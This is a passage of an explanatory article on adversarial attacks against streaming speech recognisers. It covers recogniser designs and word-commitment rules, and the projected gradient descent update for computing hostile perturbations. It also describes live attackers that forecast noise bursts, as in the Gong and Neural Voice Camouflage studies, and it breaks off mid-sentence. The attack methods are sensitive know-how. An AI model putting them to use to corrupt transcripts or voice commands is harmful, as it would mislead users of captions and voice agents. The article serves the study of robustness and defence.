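# Adversarial robustness of live speech recognition that fixes text before the speaker has finished

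## How does speech recognition work, and how can sound be made to fool it?

In automatic speech recognition, a computer converts spoken language into written text. People use it for captions, dictation, voice assistants and simultaneous translation. Some recognisers wait for a complete recording before producing text, but a streaming recogniser produces text while the audio is still arriving. Its first guesses, called partial results, are ones it may still revise. Once it will no longer revise a word, that word is committed text. The commitment delay is the time between the end of the spoken word and the point when its text is committed.

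An adversarial attack on a speech recogniser adds sound to speech in order to change the transcript. The added sound can be too faint for a listener to notice and still turn the transcript into nonsense or a sentence the attacker chose. Robustness is harder to judge in a streaming system, which commits words before the audio that follows them has arrived. An attacker might therefore corrupt a word that the recogniser would have corrected using later speech. It is unclear whether a longer delay before committing words helps, because it gives the recogniser more speech to use but also leaves more time for hostile sound to arrive before the text becomes final.

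### From sound to text

The sentence "there's a heavy storm coming on i cried pointing towards the horizon" comes from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks that many experiments in this field use. A microphone turns the reader's voice into a waveform, a list of numbers that track air pressure. At a common sampling rate of 16 kHz, one second of speech gives 16,000 numbers.

The recogniser first cuts the waveform into frames. The models in *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021) use 25 ms frames that start 10 ms apart, so neighbouring frames overlap and a second of speech yields about 100 of them. *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems* (Zhan, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes how each frame is usually processed. A Fourier transform measures its energy at each frequency, and a set of filters modelled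 on human hearing groups the frequencies into bands. Lu and colleagues used 80 bands, so a four-second sentence becomes a grid of roughly 400 columns and 80 rows.

A large neural network called the encoder turns this grid into a shorter sequence of vectors, each describing a moment of sound in context. An important design choice is how much context the encoder uses: the whole recording, past frames only, or past frames plus a little of the future. A decoder then turns the vectors into text, usually a few letters at a time.

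### Three families of recogniser

Recognisers differ in what the decoder takes into account when it outputs the next piece of text. The survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) gives the probability formulas that these differences follow from.

A CTC model (the letters stand for connectionist temporal classification) assigns one label to every encoder vector. The label is either a piece of text or a special "blank". To get the transcript, the system merges consecutive identical labels and then removes the blanks, so that the ten labels s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank come out as "see". Many label sequences A lead to the same text, and the model adds up their probabilities:

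P(text | audio) = Σ_A Π_t P(a_t | h_t)

Here h_t is the encoder's vector at time t, and a_t is the label at that time. The formula does not include the labels already output. Information can still pass between frames inside the encoder, and *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) notes that an encoder with an attention mechanism loosens the independence assumption in this way.

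A transducer, or RNN-T, still moves through the audio frame by frame and uses the blank, but it adds a second network that summarises the text output so far. Each factor in the product becomes P(a | h_t, c_1 … c_i), where c_1 … c_i are the pieces of text already output. The model can output several pieces at one frame, or none, and it moves to the next frame when it outputs a blank.

An attention encoder-decoder writes text token by token (a token is a short piece of text) rather than in step with the audio. For each token i, it computes a weight α_{t,i} for every encoder vector h_t and takes the weighted average v_i = Σ_t α_{t,i} h_t. Token i depends on v_i and all the tokens before it. The model stops when it outputs an end-of-sentence symbol. Whisper, the open recogniser OpenAI released in 2022, is a model of this type.

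CTC models and transducers can run on incomplete audio because they process it in order. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that the encoder must also work from past audio and at most a limited amount of future audio. A CTC model whose encoder uses the entire recording cannot start transcribing until the recording ends. Knowing that an experiment used a CTC model or a transducer is therefore not enough to tell whether the recogniser was streaming.

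An attention encoder-decoder needs more changes to work live, since its weighted average runs over every frame. Some designs confine the average to one block of audio at a time and use a special symbol to move the decoder to the next block. Others add a module that scans the frames from left to right and picks the points at which to write. In triggered attention, a CTC model signals when the decoder should act. The families also differ in how far a disturbance of one word can spread to later words.

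### Chunks and look-ahead

A streaming recogniser usually processes audio in chunks, short blocks that it handles in one step. Jia, Tamm and Van hamme (2026), in *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR*, worked mainly with chunks of 768 ms. Their recogniser commits to its text early and cannot change it afterwards. If a chunk boundary falls inside the word "Irish", for example, the system may write "Iris", though with one more chunk of audio it gets the word right.

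A recogniser's look-ahead, also called right context, is the later audio it receives before it commits to a word. On LibriSpeech's cleaner test set, the recogniser of Jia and colleagues had a word error rate (roughly, the share of words it got wrong) of 8.5% with no look-ahead, at a median commitment delay of 238 ms. With one future chunk, the error rate fell to 6.7% and the delay rose to 860 ms. With four, the error rate fell only slightly further, to 6.5%, while the delay rose to 2.9 seconds. With the whole recording, the error rate was 4.5%. The delays exclude computing time, and these results are for one model. *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (2026), on another system that commits its text chunk by chunk, found that the second 0.27 seconds of look-ahead lowered the error rate by nearly as much as the first, 1.24 percentage points compared with 1.27.

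The true look-ahead can be much longer than the nominal one because encoders stack many layers. If each layer lets a chunk draw on the next chunk, the look-ahead grows by one chunk per layer, since by the second layer that next chunk already contains information from the one after it. In a 12-layer encoder like that of Jia and colleagues, this would add up to more than nine seconds of audio. They prevent this by barring a future chunk from drawing on anything later than itself.

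### Counting the errors

Word error rate (WER) compares a transcript with the words actually spoken. It adds the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I, and divides by the number of words spoken, N:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

*Chunking Defense for Adversarial Attacks on ASR*, a 2022 conference paper by Shao, Villalba and colleagues, contains several transcripts of the storm sentence under attack. One begins "where is a heavy storm" and has "twinning" in place of "pointing". Compared with the 12-word original, it has two substitutions ("where" for "there's", and "twinning") and one insertion ("is"), so the WER is 3/12, or 25%. If the recogniser had also dropped "on", that deletion would have raised the WER to 4/12.

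A stronger attack produced "when she heavily get no money to buy drink with she sold his furniture". None of the 14 words belongs to the original. There are 12 substitutions and two insertions, so the WER is 14/12, or 117%. The output differs from the sentence the attackers wanted by only one word, "heavily" instead of "could". The error rate measured against the attackers' sentence, called the target WER, is therefore 1/14, or 7%. A low target WER means that the attack succeeded. The attack was less successful on average. Over 100 test sentences, the same settings gave an average target WER of 42% on one recogniser and 19% on another. Neither recogniser fixed its text early, since both decoders received the encoder's output for the full utterance.

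Word error rate (WER) is a poor measure of how much meaning survives an attack. Lu and colleagues attacked an attention encoder-decoder recogniser that used the whole recording, and they show its transcript of the sentence "i really liked that account of himself better than anything else he said". The recogniser inserted so many words that the transcript has 16 errors against 13 original words, a WER of 123%. Yet six of the original words survive in order, including the final "anything else he said". For this reason, Lu and colleagues preferred to study attacks meant to produce a fixed sentence.

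### How loud may the added sound be?

An attacker adds a sound δ, called a perturbation, to the speech x, so the recogniser receives x + δ. Studying attacks with no limit on δ would be pointless, because anyone can drown out a speaker. Researchers therefore cap the size of δ in one of two common ways.

The simpler cap is on amplitude: no sample of the waveform may change by more than a fixed amount ε. The other is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the speech with that of the perturbation, in decibels:

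SNR = 10 · log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²)

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared samples. At 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the energy of the perturbation and about ten times its amplitude. At 40 dB, the energy ratio is 10,000. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) hold their attacks to 20 dB and argue against amplitude caps, saying that the ear responds to energy and not to the size of single samples. An amplitude cap does guarantee a minimum energy ratio, though not the reverse. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) ensured a ratio of at least 27 dB, or about 500 times the energy, by capping every sample at about 4.5% of the speech's typical (root-mean-square) amplitude.

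Figures from different papers should be compared with care because they are calculated differently. Xie and colleagues compute the SNR over only the three seconds that they disturb. Over a full 15-second recording of even loudness, the same burst would have an SNR of 27 dB instead of 20 dB. Lu and colleagues compare peaks instead of energy and reverse the sign, so a higher figure means a louder perturbation. They did not try to make their perturbations inaudible, and some peaked 6 dB above the speech.

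According to *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021), the attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2018 has no fixed cap and searches for the smallest perturbation that still yields the chosen sentence. The SNR is then measured as a result of the experiment rather than set in advance.

### How an attacker computes the perturbation

An untargeted attack only has to make the transcript wrong, while a targeted attack has to make the system output a specific sentence. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, call untargeted attacks much easier, since gibberish is enough.

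The attacker's knowledge of the model also matters. An attacker with white-box access has the model's structure and parameters, while one with black-box access can at most submit audio and see the output. Black-box access can be enough for a strong attack. Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations on publicly available recognisers and played them, unchanged, to private versions that had been trained further for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, although the attacker never queried the private models while preparing the sound. These tests used complete utterances, not live recognition that fixes text early.

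The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). A recogniser is a chain of calculations, and its parameters make it possible to work out how a tiny change in each sample would alter the model's loss L, a number that grows as the correct transcript y becomes less probable. PGD starts from silence, δ = 0, and repeats one step:

δ ← clip_ε( δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(f(x + δ), y)) )

The gradient ∇_δ L gives the direction in which to change each sample to raise the loss. The attacker moves every sample a small distance α in that direction, then clips any total change larger than ε back to that limit. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired sentence and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that sentence.

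The number of steps makes a large difference. With the same amplitude cap, Shao and colleagues got gibberish after seven steps, at an SNR of 3 dB. After 500 smaller steps, they got the near-perfect sentence about the furniture with a much quieter perturbation, at an SNR of 20 dB.

Computed noise also does much more harm than random noise of the same strength. Olivier and Raj attacked the largest Whisper model of 2022, which had a WER of 1.6% on their clean test sentences. White noise as strong as the speech itself, at 0 dB, raised this to 33%. A PGD perturbation at 35 dB, with about a three-thousandth of the speech's energy, raised it to 45%. The results of Nafez and colleagues on later versions of Whisper give no reason to think that the weakness has gone away. In these tests, both Whisper and the attacker had the whole recording. Computing a single perturbation took about two minutes for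 the medium-sized model, and Olivier and Raj said that nobody could yet use the method on people as they spoke.

### Who hears the future?

PGD in this form requires an offline attacker, who has the whole recording and can alter any part of it before playing it. Such an attacker could upload a doctored file or prepare a recorded message for a telephone call, but could not use this method to spoil the transcript of another person's live speech in the same room. As Xie and colleagues observe, the speaker has already said the words by the time the calculation ends.

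*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes this second situation formally. A live attacker hears only past speech and can add sound only to future speech. If processing takes d time steps, the perturbation at time t can depend only on the speech up to t − d − 1. Listening longer gives the attacker better information but leaves less speech to disturb. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) applied the idea to speech recognition with attacks that predict the sound they will need. A universal perturbation, which adds the same precomputed sound to every utterance, requires no listening.

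Zhan and colleagues distinguish between audio fed straight into the recogniser as a file and audio played through a loudspeaker into a room, where echo and background noise alter it. An offline attacker may use either method.

The recogniser may fix its text while the speaker is still talking or only at the end. Two kinds of attacker and two kinds of recogniser give four combinations.

| | Recogniser settles its text after the whole utterance | Recogniser commits text while speech continues |
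|---|---|---|
| **Offline attacker** | A doctored file goes to a transcription service. Tested by Olivier and Raj and by Nafez and colleagues. | A prepared recording plays into a call with live captions. Shao and colleagues came near: one of their encoders had limited look-ahead, but decoding waited for the full sequence. |
| **Live attacker** | A loudspeaker disturbs a talk that a recogniser transcribes afterwards. Tested by Gong and colleagues on short voice commands and by Xie and colleagues on full sentences. | A loudspeaker disturbs a talk while its captions appear. |

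"Real-time" in a paper's title usually describes only the attacker. Gong and colleagues state that their target decides from the entire segment. Xie and colleagues let the attacker listen for one to four seconds and then add three seconds of sound, but the recogniser they attacked transcribed the complete utterance, including any undisturbed speech after the attack. Neither group tested the lower right-hand case.

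Results for recognisers that process the whole utterance do not carry over directly to streaming recognisers. A recogniser with the whole utterance can use clean speech after a disturbance to repair the damaged words, while a streaming recogniser can do this only within its look-ahead. On the other hand, hostile sound late in an utterance can change the beginning of a transcript that is still open, but it cannot change text that has already been committed.

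## When does a provisional word become final?

A word can still be corrected or corrupted until the recogniser commits it. *Confucius4-R2T2* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a recogniser that never revises its output. If y_t is the text released by time t, then y_t must be the beginning of y_t′ for every later time t′. The recogniser can add new words to the end, but it cannot change words it has already released.

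The encoder's design does not determine whether a system revises its output. An encoder that uses only past audio may feed a decoder that still rewrites its text. A recogniser that reprocesses all the audio at every step can satisfy the definition if the software around it never retracts a word. A system that outputs nothing until the speaker has finished can also satisfy it, so the property means little without figures for accuracy and delay. The rules below trade accuracy against delay in different ways, and some systems combine them.

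### Writing each word once

Greedy decoding is the simplest rule. At each step the recogniser picks the most probable symbol, adds it to the text and never changes it. In a CTC model or a transducer, picking the blank symbol amounts to waiting for more sound.

Large language models have no blank, so recognisers built on them need a substitute. Takagi, Washizaki and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Delayed Streams Modeling for LLM-based Streaming ASR*, have their model compute a waiting probability b_t for every 80 ms frame. The probability of writing text token v is then

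P(v) = (1 − b_t) · P_LM(v)

where P_LM is the language model's own distribution over text. When b_t exceeds 0.5, the system moves to the next frame without writing anything. On LibriSpeech it did so at 67% of steps.

Greedy decoding is risky because it never revises its first guess. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I have two cats", which they transcribed repeatedly, adding 80 ms of audio each time. After 0.24 seconds the transcript was "I have". It became "I have to" at 0.48 seconds, "I have too" at 0.64 seconds, and "I have two" only at 0.80 seconds. A recogniser that finalised each word as soon as it appeared would have kept "to".

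To fix this, they trained an existing recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, to recognise such moments. They ran it over each training recording in the same way and looked for the longest transcript so far that matched the beginning of its transcript of the full recording. The training target was this matching transcript, followed by a special WAIT token wherever the model's output was still unsettled. In the example, the target from 0.48 to 0.72 seconds is "I have" followed by WAIT.

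With 160 ms chunks and no revisions, the retrained model had an average error rate of 6.4% over 13 English and Chinese test sets. The original model had 5.2% when given each full recording. Holding back the most recent token until the next update lowered the retrained model's error rate to 5.8%. The original model had an error rate of 21% with the same chunk size and one-token delay. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the model when to wait, and little from holding back a token.

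### Keeping several candidates open

In beam search, the recogniser keeps a fixed number of candidate transcripts, extends each as audio arrives and ranks them by total probability. The screen usually shows the leading candidate, so the text can change when the ranking does.

Suppose "I have to" has a probability of 0.5 and "I have two" has 0.3. The next word sounds like "cats". If the model gives "cats" a probability of 0.01 after "I have to" and 0.2 after "I have two", the combined probabilities become 0.005 and 0.06. The second candidate is now more likely, so "to" on the screen becomes "two".

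Such a change can affect text from an earlier chunk. The transducer system in *TurboBias 2.0* (2026) stores the candidates, their scores and the decoder state at the end of each chunk, and continues from them when the next chunk arrives.

Beam search needs an additional rule to decide when a word is final. A system can safely finalize the opening words that all surviving candidates share, because the search only adds to the end of a candidate. But a candidate with different opening words can survive for a long time, and live systems often cannot wait for the search to drop it.

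Most words gain nothing from a wait, so a rule that delays all of them wastes time. Jia and colleagues instead vary the wait word by word in a chunked recogniser that keeps 20 candidates. After each chunk, the system commits tokens up to the first doubtful one, then waits for another chunk and decodes the rest again. A token counts as doubtful if the model's confidence in it falls below a threshold, or if a small additional model predicts that more audio would correct it. On LibriSpeech's cleaner test set, this method matched the best WER of any fixed wait, 6.5%. Its median commitment delay was 306 ms, compared with 860 ms for a fixed wait of one chunk.

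### Agreement between successive transcripts

Whisper and similar models are designed to transcribe complete recordings and have no built-in way to wait for more audio. They can still produce live text if the software reruns them on the growing audio after each new chunk and commits the longest beginning shared by the two latest transcripts. Liu, Spanakis and Niehues (2020) called this rule local agreement in *Low-Latency Sequence-to-Sequence Speech Recognition and Translation by Partial Hypothesis Selection*. The system commits nothing after the first chunk because it has no earlier transcript for comparison.

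The table applies the rule to the storm sentence from the previous section, with one-second chunks. The timings and mistakes are made up, and the example assumes that computing takes no time. The word "there's" ends at 0.3 s, "a" at 0.4 s, "heavy" at 0.8 s, "storm" at 1.2 s, "coming" at 1.6 s and "on" at 1.9 s.

| Audio received | Transcript | Newly committed, with the wait since the end of the word | Still provisional |
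|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | there's a heavy store | nothing | there's a heavy store |
| 2.0 s | there's a heavy storm coming in | there's (1.7 s), a (1.6 s), heavy (1.2 s) | storm coming in |
| 3.0 s | there's a heavy storm coming on i cried | storm (1.8 s), coming (1.4 s) | on i cried |

The first chunk boundary cuts "storm" in half, and the recogniser writes "store". "Storm" therefore has to appear correctly at 2.0 seconds and again at 3.0 seconds before it is final. "On" ended at 1.9 seconds, but the second transcript has "in", so "on" cannot become final until 4.0 seconds, 2.1 seconds after the speaker finished saying it.

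Agreement shows only that a word is stable, and a stable word can be wrong. If the third transcript had repeated "in", the mistake would have become permanent. Such mistakes are rare on clean audiobook speech. Jia and colleagues, who use agreement within their wait-or-commit scheme, counted 191 words out of about 52,600 that the rule made final but more audio would have changed. The overall WER stayed at 6.5%. Their count does not cover audio that an attacker has designed to produce the same mistake twice.

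Macháček, Dabre and Bojar (2023), in *Turning Whisper into Real-Time Transcription System*, built the rule into Whisper-Streaming, a program that makes Whisper usable for live captions. At each update, Whisper transcribes the whole audio buffer again, from the start of the current sentence. If the new transcript differs from text the program has already committed, the program keeps the committed text. In the storm example, "there's" would stay on the screen even if a later transcript began with "there is".

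A word that ends at a random point in a chunk waits an average of half a chunk to appear in a transcript and another chunk to be confirmed. Disagreements lengthen the wait. Using one-second chunks of English speeches from the European Parliament, Macháček and colleagues measured an average wait of 1.9 seconds without computing time and 3.6 seconds with computing time on a fast graphics processor. The WER was 8.1%, compared with 7.9% when Whisper had the whole recording.

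Halving the chunks to 0.5 seconds cut the total delay by only about a third of a second, to 3.3 seconds, because computing now took up most of the delay. *WhisperFlow* (2024) attributes this to each word having to pass through at least two full rounds of processing. *WhisperPipe* (2026) shortens the rounds by cutting the buffer at the end of the last committed word, whereas Whisper-Streaming usually keeps the audio until the sentence is complete.

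Liu and colleagues compared agreement with two cruder rules. One, hold-n, commits everything except the last n tokens. If each word counts as one token, holding back two would have fixed "storm" at 2.0 seconds in the example, one second earlier than agreement did. But hold-n holds back the same number of tokens regardless of the recogniser's confidence in them. On How2, a collection of instruction videos, holding back four tokens gave a WER of 17.8%, while agreement gave 15.8% with slightly less delay.

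The other rule, wait-k, waits for a few chunks and then writes at a constant rate. It did worse than hold-n because people do not speak at a constant rate. At two tokens per second it came close to the accuracy of the agreement rule, but most of the text appeared after the speaker had finished.

### A fixed delay after every word

In delayed streams modelling, audio and text run on the same clock, with the text a set distance behind. During training, a word that ends at time e_k has its text placed at frame

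t_k = ⌈e_k / 80 ms⌉ + τ

where τ is the delay in frames and the brackets mean rounding up. "Heavy", which ends at 0.80 seconds, falls in frame 10. With a delay of six frames, or 480 ms, its text starts at frame 16, which is 1.28 seconds into the recording. Frames without text hold a padding symbol that tells the model to wait.

*Voxtral Realtime* (2026) describes an open recogniser from Mistral AI that works in this way. During training, Mistral randomly varied the delay from 80 to 2400 ms in steps of 80 ms, and fed the chosen value into the decoder along with the speech. A user can set any of these delays at run time without retraining the model. The model has learned from examples how long to wait, and no external timer enforces the delay. At every frame, it outputs either the padding symbol or a piece of text. Huang and colleagues list Voxtral Realtime among the recognisers that do not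 revise released text.

The rule treats all words alike. In *Look Less, Hear Better*, Zheng (2026) objects that many words are clear well before they end, but training on a fixed schedule teaches the model to delay them.

### Waiting until the speaker stops

An endpointer detects that the speaker has finished, often from a stretch of silence, and the recogniser then commits any words that are still provisional. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that shows text while the person is talking and may revise it as more audio arrives. After the endpointer fires, the recogniser uses the complete utterance to refresh and finalise the transcript.

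Early words take longest to become final under this rule. If the storm sentence lasts four seconds and the endpointer needs half a second of silence, "there's" becomes final 4.2 seconds after the speaker said it, and "horizon" after 0.5 seconds. For an attacker, such a system resembles one that transcribes recordings. A recogniser that shows live text therefore does not necessarily commit to words early.

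The final pass exists because the live text is less accurate. For the previous version, *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports an English word error rate of 13.4% at a nominal delay of 400 ms and 11.8% in the non-streaming setting. The Chinese character error rates were 9.2% and 8.0%.

### What delay buys when nobody interferes

Liu and colleagues reported in 2020 that local agreement cut the delay on How2 by 83%, to 0.8 seconds, but raised the word error rate by about one percentage point. Their recogniser's error rate was 14.9% when it had the whole utterance.

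The 0.8 seconds is how much later text appeared than in a system that released every chunk's output immediately. The How2 transcripts carry no word timings, so Liu and colleagues could not measure the delay a viewer would have experienced between each word and its text. Both figures in the comparison therefore leave out the immediate-release system's own delay. Adding it to both would not change the saving of roughly 3.7 seconds, but the reduction would be less than 83%.

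Results for fixed-delay systems show more clearly how much each additional fraction of a second reduces errors. On LibriSpeech's cleaner test set, Voxtral Realtime had a WER of 2.5% at a delay of 240 ms, 2.1% at 480 ms, 2.0% at 960 ms and 1.8% at 2400 ms. Whisper also had a WER of 1.8% when given the whole recording. Waiting helped more on the harder LibriSpeech test set, where Voxtral Realtime's WER fell from 7.2% to 4.0% over the same range, a larger reduction in both absolute and relative terms. Takagi and colleagues found similar diminishing returns with their own fixed-delay model, whose errors fell as the delay increased to 480 ms but hardly changed from 480 to 800 ms.

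These delays are settings, and Zheng checked them against the model's actual delays. For each correctly recognised word, Zheng subtracted the time the word ended from the amount of audio the model had consumed when it wrote the last piece of the word. This measure excludes computing time. The WERs are averages over eight English test sets, ranging from audiobooks to meetings and earnings calls. Zheng also trained the model further with a reward that combined accuracy and speed.

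| Delay setting | WER of Voxtral Realtime | Its median measured delay | WER after Zheng's training | Median measured delay after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 12.7% | 0.77 s | 8.8% | 0.74 s |
| 240 ms | 9.6% | 0.93 s | 8.2% | 0.86 s |
| 480 ms | 8.3% | 1.17 s | 7.8% | 1.04 s |
| 960 ms | 7.8% | 1.65 s | 7.7% | 1.53 s |

At the shortest setting, the original model's median delay was nearly ten times the set delay. The measured median exceeds the setting by 0.69 seconds in all four rows, so the extra delay is nearly constant. Zheng attributes it to decoder hesitation and to the further tokens the decoder needs to settle a word. The output format also adds some delay, because the model outputs one token per 80 ms frame and starts each group of words with a marker. A word of three pieces therefore takes several frames to write.

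The measured delay should be the starting point for estimating how much hostile sound can reach the recogniser before a word is final. At the 480 ms setting, the measured delay is more than a second.

The table also shows that how much accuracy is lost at shorter settings depends on training. Raising the setting from 80 to 960 ms lowered the WER by 4.9 points before Zheng's additional training, but by only 1.1 points afterwards. Much of the extra error at the shortest setting therefore came from the model making poor use of the audio it had, rather than from a shortage of audio.

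Zheng measured delay only on correctly recognised words, so a model could look fast by writing very little. To prevent this, the reward gave credit for speed only when the transcript matched a minimum share of the spoken words. Other published delays have the same weakness. Jia and colleagues also measure only correctly recognised words, which are about 94% of the words in clean speech. If an attack ruined most of a transcript, a median calculated this way would describe only the few words still recognised correctly.

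Published delays also differ in the event they are measured to, and the following two are not commitment delays in the sense used here. The Qwen-Audio-3.0 system has a display delay below 300 ms in its fastest configuration, measured to when a word first appears on the screen, where it may still change. *Earlybird* (Mahendrakar, 2026) measures to when a word appears correctly for the last time, which is known only after the utterance is over. By this measure, Whisper's "base" model, run again every 0.48 seconds on all the audio so far, had a median delay of 90 ms on clean audiobook speech. Nothing in that set-up committed the words, and no user could have known at the time that they would stay.

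### Partial and final text in products

Soniox, a company that sells speech recognition to software developers, sends its customers a stream of tokens, each marked as partial or final. In an example from its documentation, a speaker says "I owe you two hundred". The text first reads "I owe you too", then "I owe you two", and becomes final only after "hundred" arrives. Numbers and words that sound alike often cause such changes.

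The service finalises a token once enough later audio has arrived to make it sufficiently certain, often well before the speaker stops. When the endpointer detects the end of the turn, the service finalises any remaining tokens. The customer's software can also send a message that finalises all partial tokens at once, for example when a user presses "send" or releases a push-to-talk button. This makes the transcript available sooner, but the recogniser can no longer use later sound that might have corrected the last words.

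Other systems offer a setting instead of a label. Voxtral Realtime lets the user set a delay in milliseconds. The model of Huang and colleagues lets the user choose the chunk size, from 80 ms to 2 seconds, and the number of recent tokens to hold back. A recogniser can also give each word a stability estimate, which is the estimated probability that the word will survive all later updates. The receiving software then shows the longest beginning of the text in which every word's estimate is above a chosen threshold. Huang and colleagues trace this method to work by McGraw and Gruenstein in 2012. Even a word with a high estimate remains provisional, because a later update can still change it.

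All three commercial services that Huang and colleagues tested sent partial results that could later change. The services' final text had average error rates between 6.0% and 8.3%. The model that never revised its text had a rate of 5.8% with one token held back and 6.4% with none. These results don't suggest that stable text has to be much less accurate, but Huang and colleagues developed the stable model themselves.

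To compare how restless such text is, *Alignment-Path Distillation from Non-streaming ASR-LLMs for Streaming Speech Recognition* (2026) counts revisions between successive partial results. The count starts from the edit distance d, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one transcript H into the next, and subtracts ordinary growth:

revisions = max(0, d(H_{t−1}, H_t) − max(0, |H_t| − |H_{t−1}|))

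The vertical bars stand for the length of a transcript. In the storm example, the step from "there's a heavy store" to "there's a heavy storm coming in" has an edit distance of three words. Two of these edits add words at the end, which leaves one revision, from "store" to "storm".

### Acting on words that may still change

Soniox advises developers to show partial text but to wait for final text before storing it, translating it or carrying out a command based on it. The company allows one exception, for software that needs the fastest possible response and can easily undo a mistake.

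Prefetching is the mildest form of this exception. Yusuf, Baskar and colleagues explain in *Speculative Speech Recognition by Audio-Prefixed Low-Rank Adaptation of Language Models*, a 2024 conference paper, that the recogniser usually writes the last word some time before the endpointer detects that the speaker has finished. A voice assistant can use this gap to send the partial text to a search engine and hold back the answer. If the final text is the same, the answer is ready; otherwise, the assistant discards it and searches again. According to Mahendrakar, a prefetching system from 2020 saved about 200 ms when the two texts matched. A wrong guess wastes only computation, provided that the request changed nothing.

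Speculative recognition starts earlier still and tries to complete the sentence before the speaker does. Yusuf and colleagues combined a transducer with a language model. The transducer transcribes the audio so far, for example "who is the pre-", and the language model suggests endings such as "president of liberia" or "press secretary". The language model also receives a summary of the audio, which helps when the recording breaks off at the beginning of a word the transducer has not yet transcribed.

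To test the method, Yusuf and colleagues cut the last second from LibriSpeech recordings, which removed about two words from each. Without speculation, the word error rate over the whole sentence was 13.6%, since the missing words counted as errors. With the single most likely ending, it was 12.5%. With the best of eight endings, it fell to 9.8%, still far from the 3.5% achieved on the complete audio. Picking the best of eight requires knowing what the speaker said, so 12.5% is closer to what an assistant could achieve by acting on one guess.

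Mahendrakar's Earlybird, a small recogniser from November 2026, applies the idea to single words. It is trained to write a word of ordinary length 300 ms before the word ends. In the storm example, where "heavy" lasts from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, the model should write the full word at 0.5 seconds, after hearing a quarter of it. On clean audiobook speech, 69% of words were correct before the speaker had finished them and did not change afterwards, compared with 32% on a more varied collection of public recordings.

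In exchange, the text is unstable. On the audiobooks, Earlybird removed 1.3 words for every word spoken, compared with 0.2 for Whistle, a recogniser that usually waits for a word to end. On spontaneous or noisy speech, Earlybird removed two to six words for every word spoken. None of this text is committed when it first appears, so software that acts on it needs another way to tell good guesses from bad ones.

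Earlybird calculates a confidence value for each word by multiplying the probabilities of the word's tokens. Among words that the speaker had not yet finished, those with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right 91 to 96% of the time. The values were less reliable on a set of spoken commands unlike the training data. A targeted attack tries to raise the same token probabilities for the wrong words, so a threshold that works on ordinary speech is not guaranteed to work on adversarial audio.

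If a voice agent places an order or sends a message based on a partial result, correcting the on-screen text later cannot undo the action. The relevant delay for that action ends when the agent acts, even if the recogniser keeps revising the text for several more seconds.

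## How can an attacker disturb words that have not been spoken yet?

The longer a live attacker listens before acting, the more of the utterance they know and the less of it they can still disturb. Gong and colleagues describe the two extremes of this tradeoff. An attacker who starts at the first instant can disturb the whole utterance but knows nothing about it, while one who waits until the end knows all of it but can no longer change any.

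Researchers have tried two approaches. The attacker can keep listening and predict which sound will do the most harm next, or prepare a sound in advance that should work whatever the person says and whenever they say it.

### Imitating an attacker who knows the future

For an utterance of n samples and a processing delay of d time steps, Gong and colleagues write the live attacker's perturbation at time t as

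δ_t = g(x_1, …, x_{t−d−1}) for d + 1 < t ≤ n, and δ_t = 0 otherwise

where x is the speech and g is whatever method turns past speech into the next bit of sound. Take a one-second command and a delay of 0.01 seconds. The sound played at 0.6 seconds can draw on the first 0.59 seconds of speech, and only the last 0.4 seconds of the command remain open to attack.

Forecasting can work because speech sounds depend on one another. In 2019 Gong and colleagues attacked a small recogniser that sorts one-second recordings into ten commands, such as "stop", "left" and "go". Only "stop" begins with "st", so its opening sounds are enough to predict the rest of the word.

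Gong and colleagues trained g to imitate an offline attacker because training it by trial and error would be difficult. Trial and error would mean playing sounds and rewarding g whenever the recogniser gets the command wrong. That reward arrives only at the end of the command and doesn't show which of the earlier sounds helped. The recogniser's confidence halfway through a word can't be used instead, since its answers on partial input are unreliable.

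Gong and colleagues restricted the attack to five bursts of noise, each 0.01 seconds long, so that only the timing was left to choose. For each one-second training recording, a search program with access to the whole recording looked for the five moments at which the bursts most reduced the recogniser's confidence in the correct word. The program needed the recogniser's confidence scores but not its parameters. They then trained a neural network to predict the same five moments from the beginning of the recording alone. During an attack, the network updates its predictions every 0.01 seconds. Each burst plays when its predicted moment arrives, or immediately if an updated prediction places that moment in the past.

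An attacker cannot take back a burst once it has played. In one recording that Gong and colleagues plot, the predictions settled only after half of the speech had passed, and by then three of the five bursts had already played.

With bursts at the highest amplitude, the live attack changed the recogniser's answer on 43.5% of recordings, and on 42.2% of a second set, which was used to train neither the recogniser nor the attack network. The offline search reached 90.5%. At most amplitudes, the live attack succeeded 30 to 50% as often as the offline one, and clearly more often than random noise.

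Not hearing future speech explains little of this gap. The live bursts came on average 0.114 seconds away from the moments the offline search had chosen, and the network's predictions were still 0.109 seconds off when it received the complete recording. Most of the error therefore came from the network's imperfect imitation of the search, partly because the search gave different answers on repeated runs. A better-trained live attacker could probably do more damage to the same recogniser.

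That recogniser gives one answer for the whole second of audio, so the experiment does not involve text that becomes final early. Gong and colleagues also left out the distortion of sound as it travels through the air.

### Forecasting the sound instead of the words

Chiquier and colleagues moved from single commands to full sentences. They designed their system, Neural Voice Camouflage, to protect people from eavesdropping. While people talk, a loudspeaker plays a faint noise intended to ruin the transcript of any recogniser that picks up their speech.

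A neural network receives the last 2 seconds of speech and produces 0.5 seconds of sound, which the loudspeaker starts to play 0.5 seconds later:

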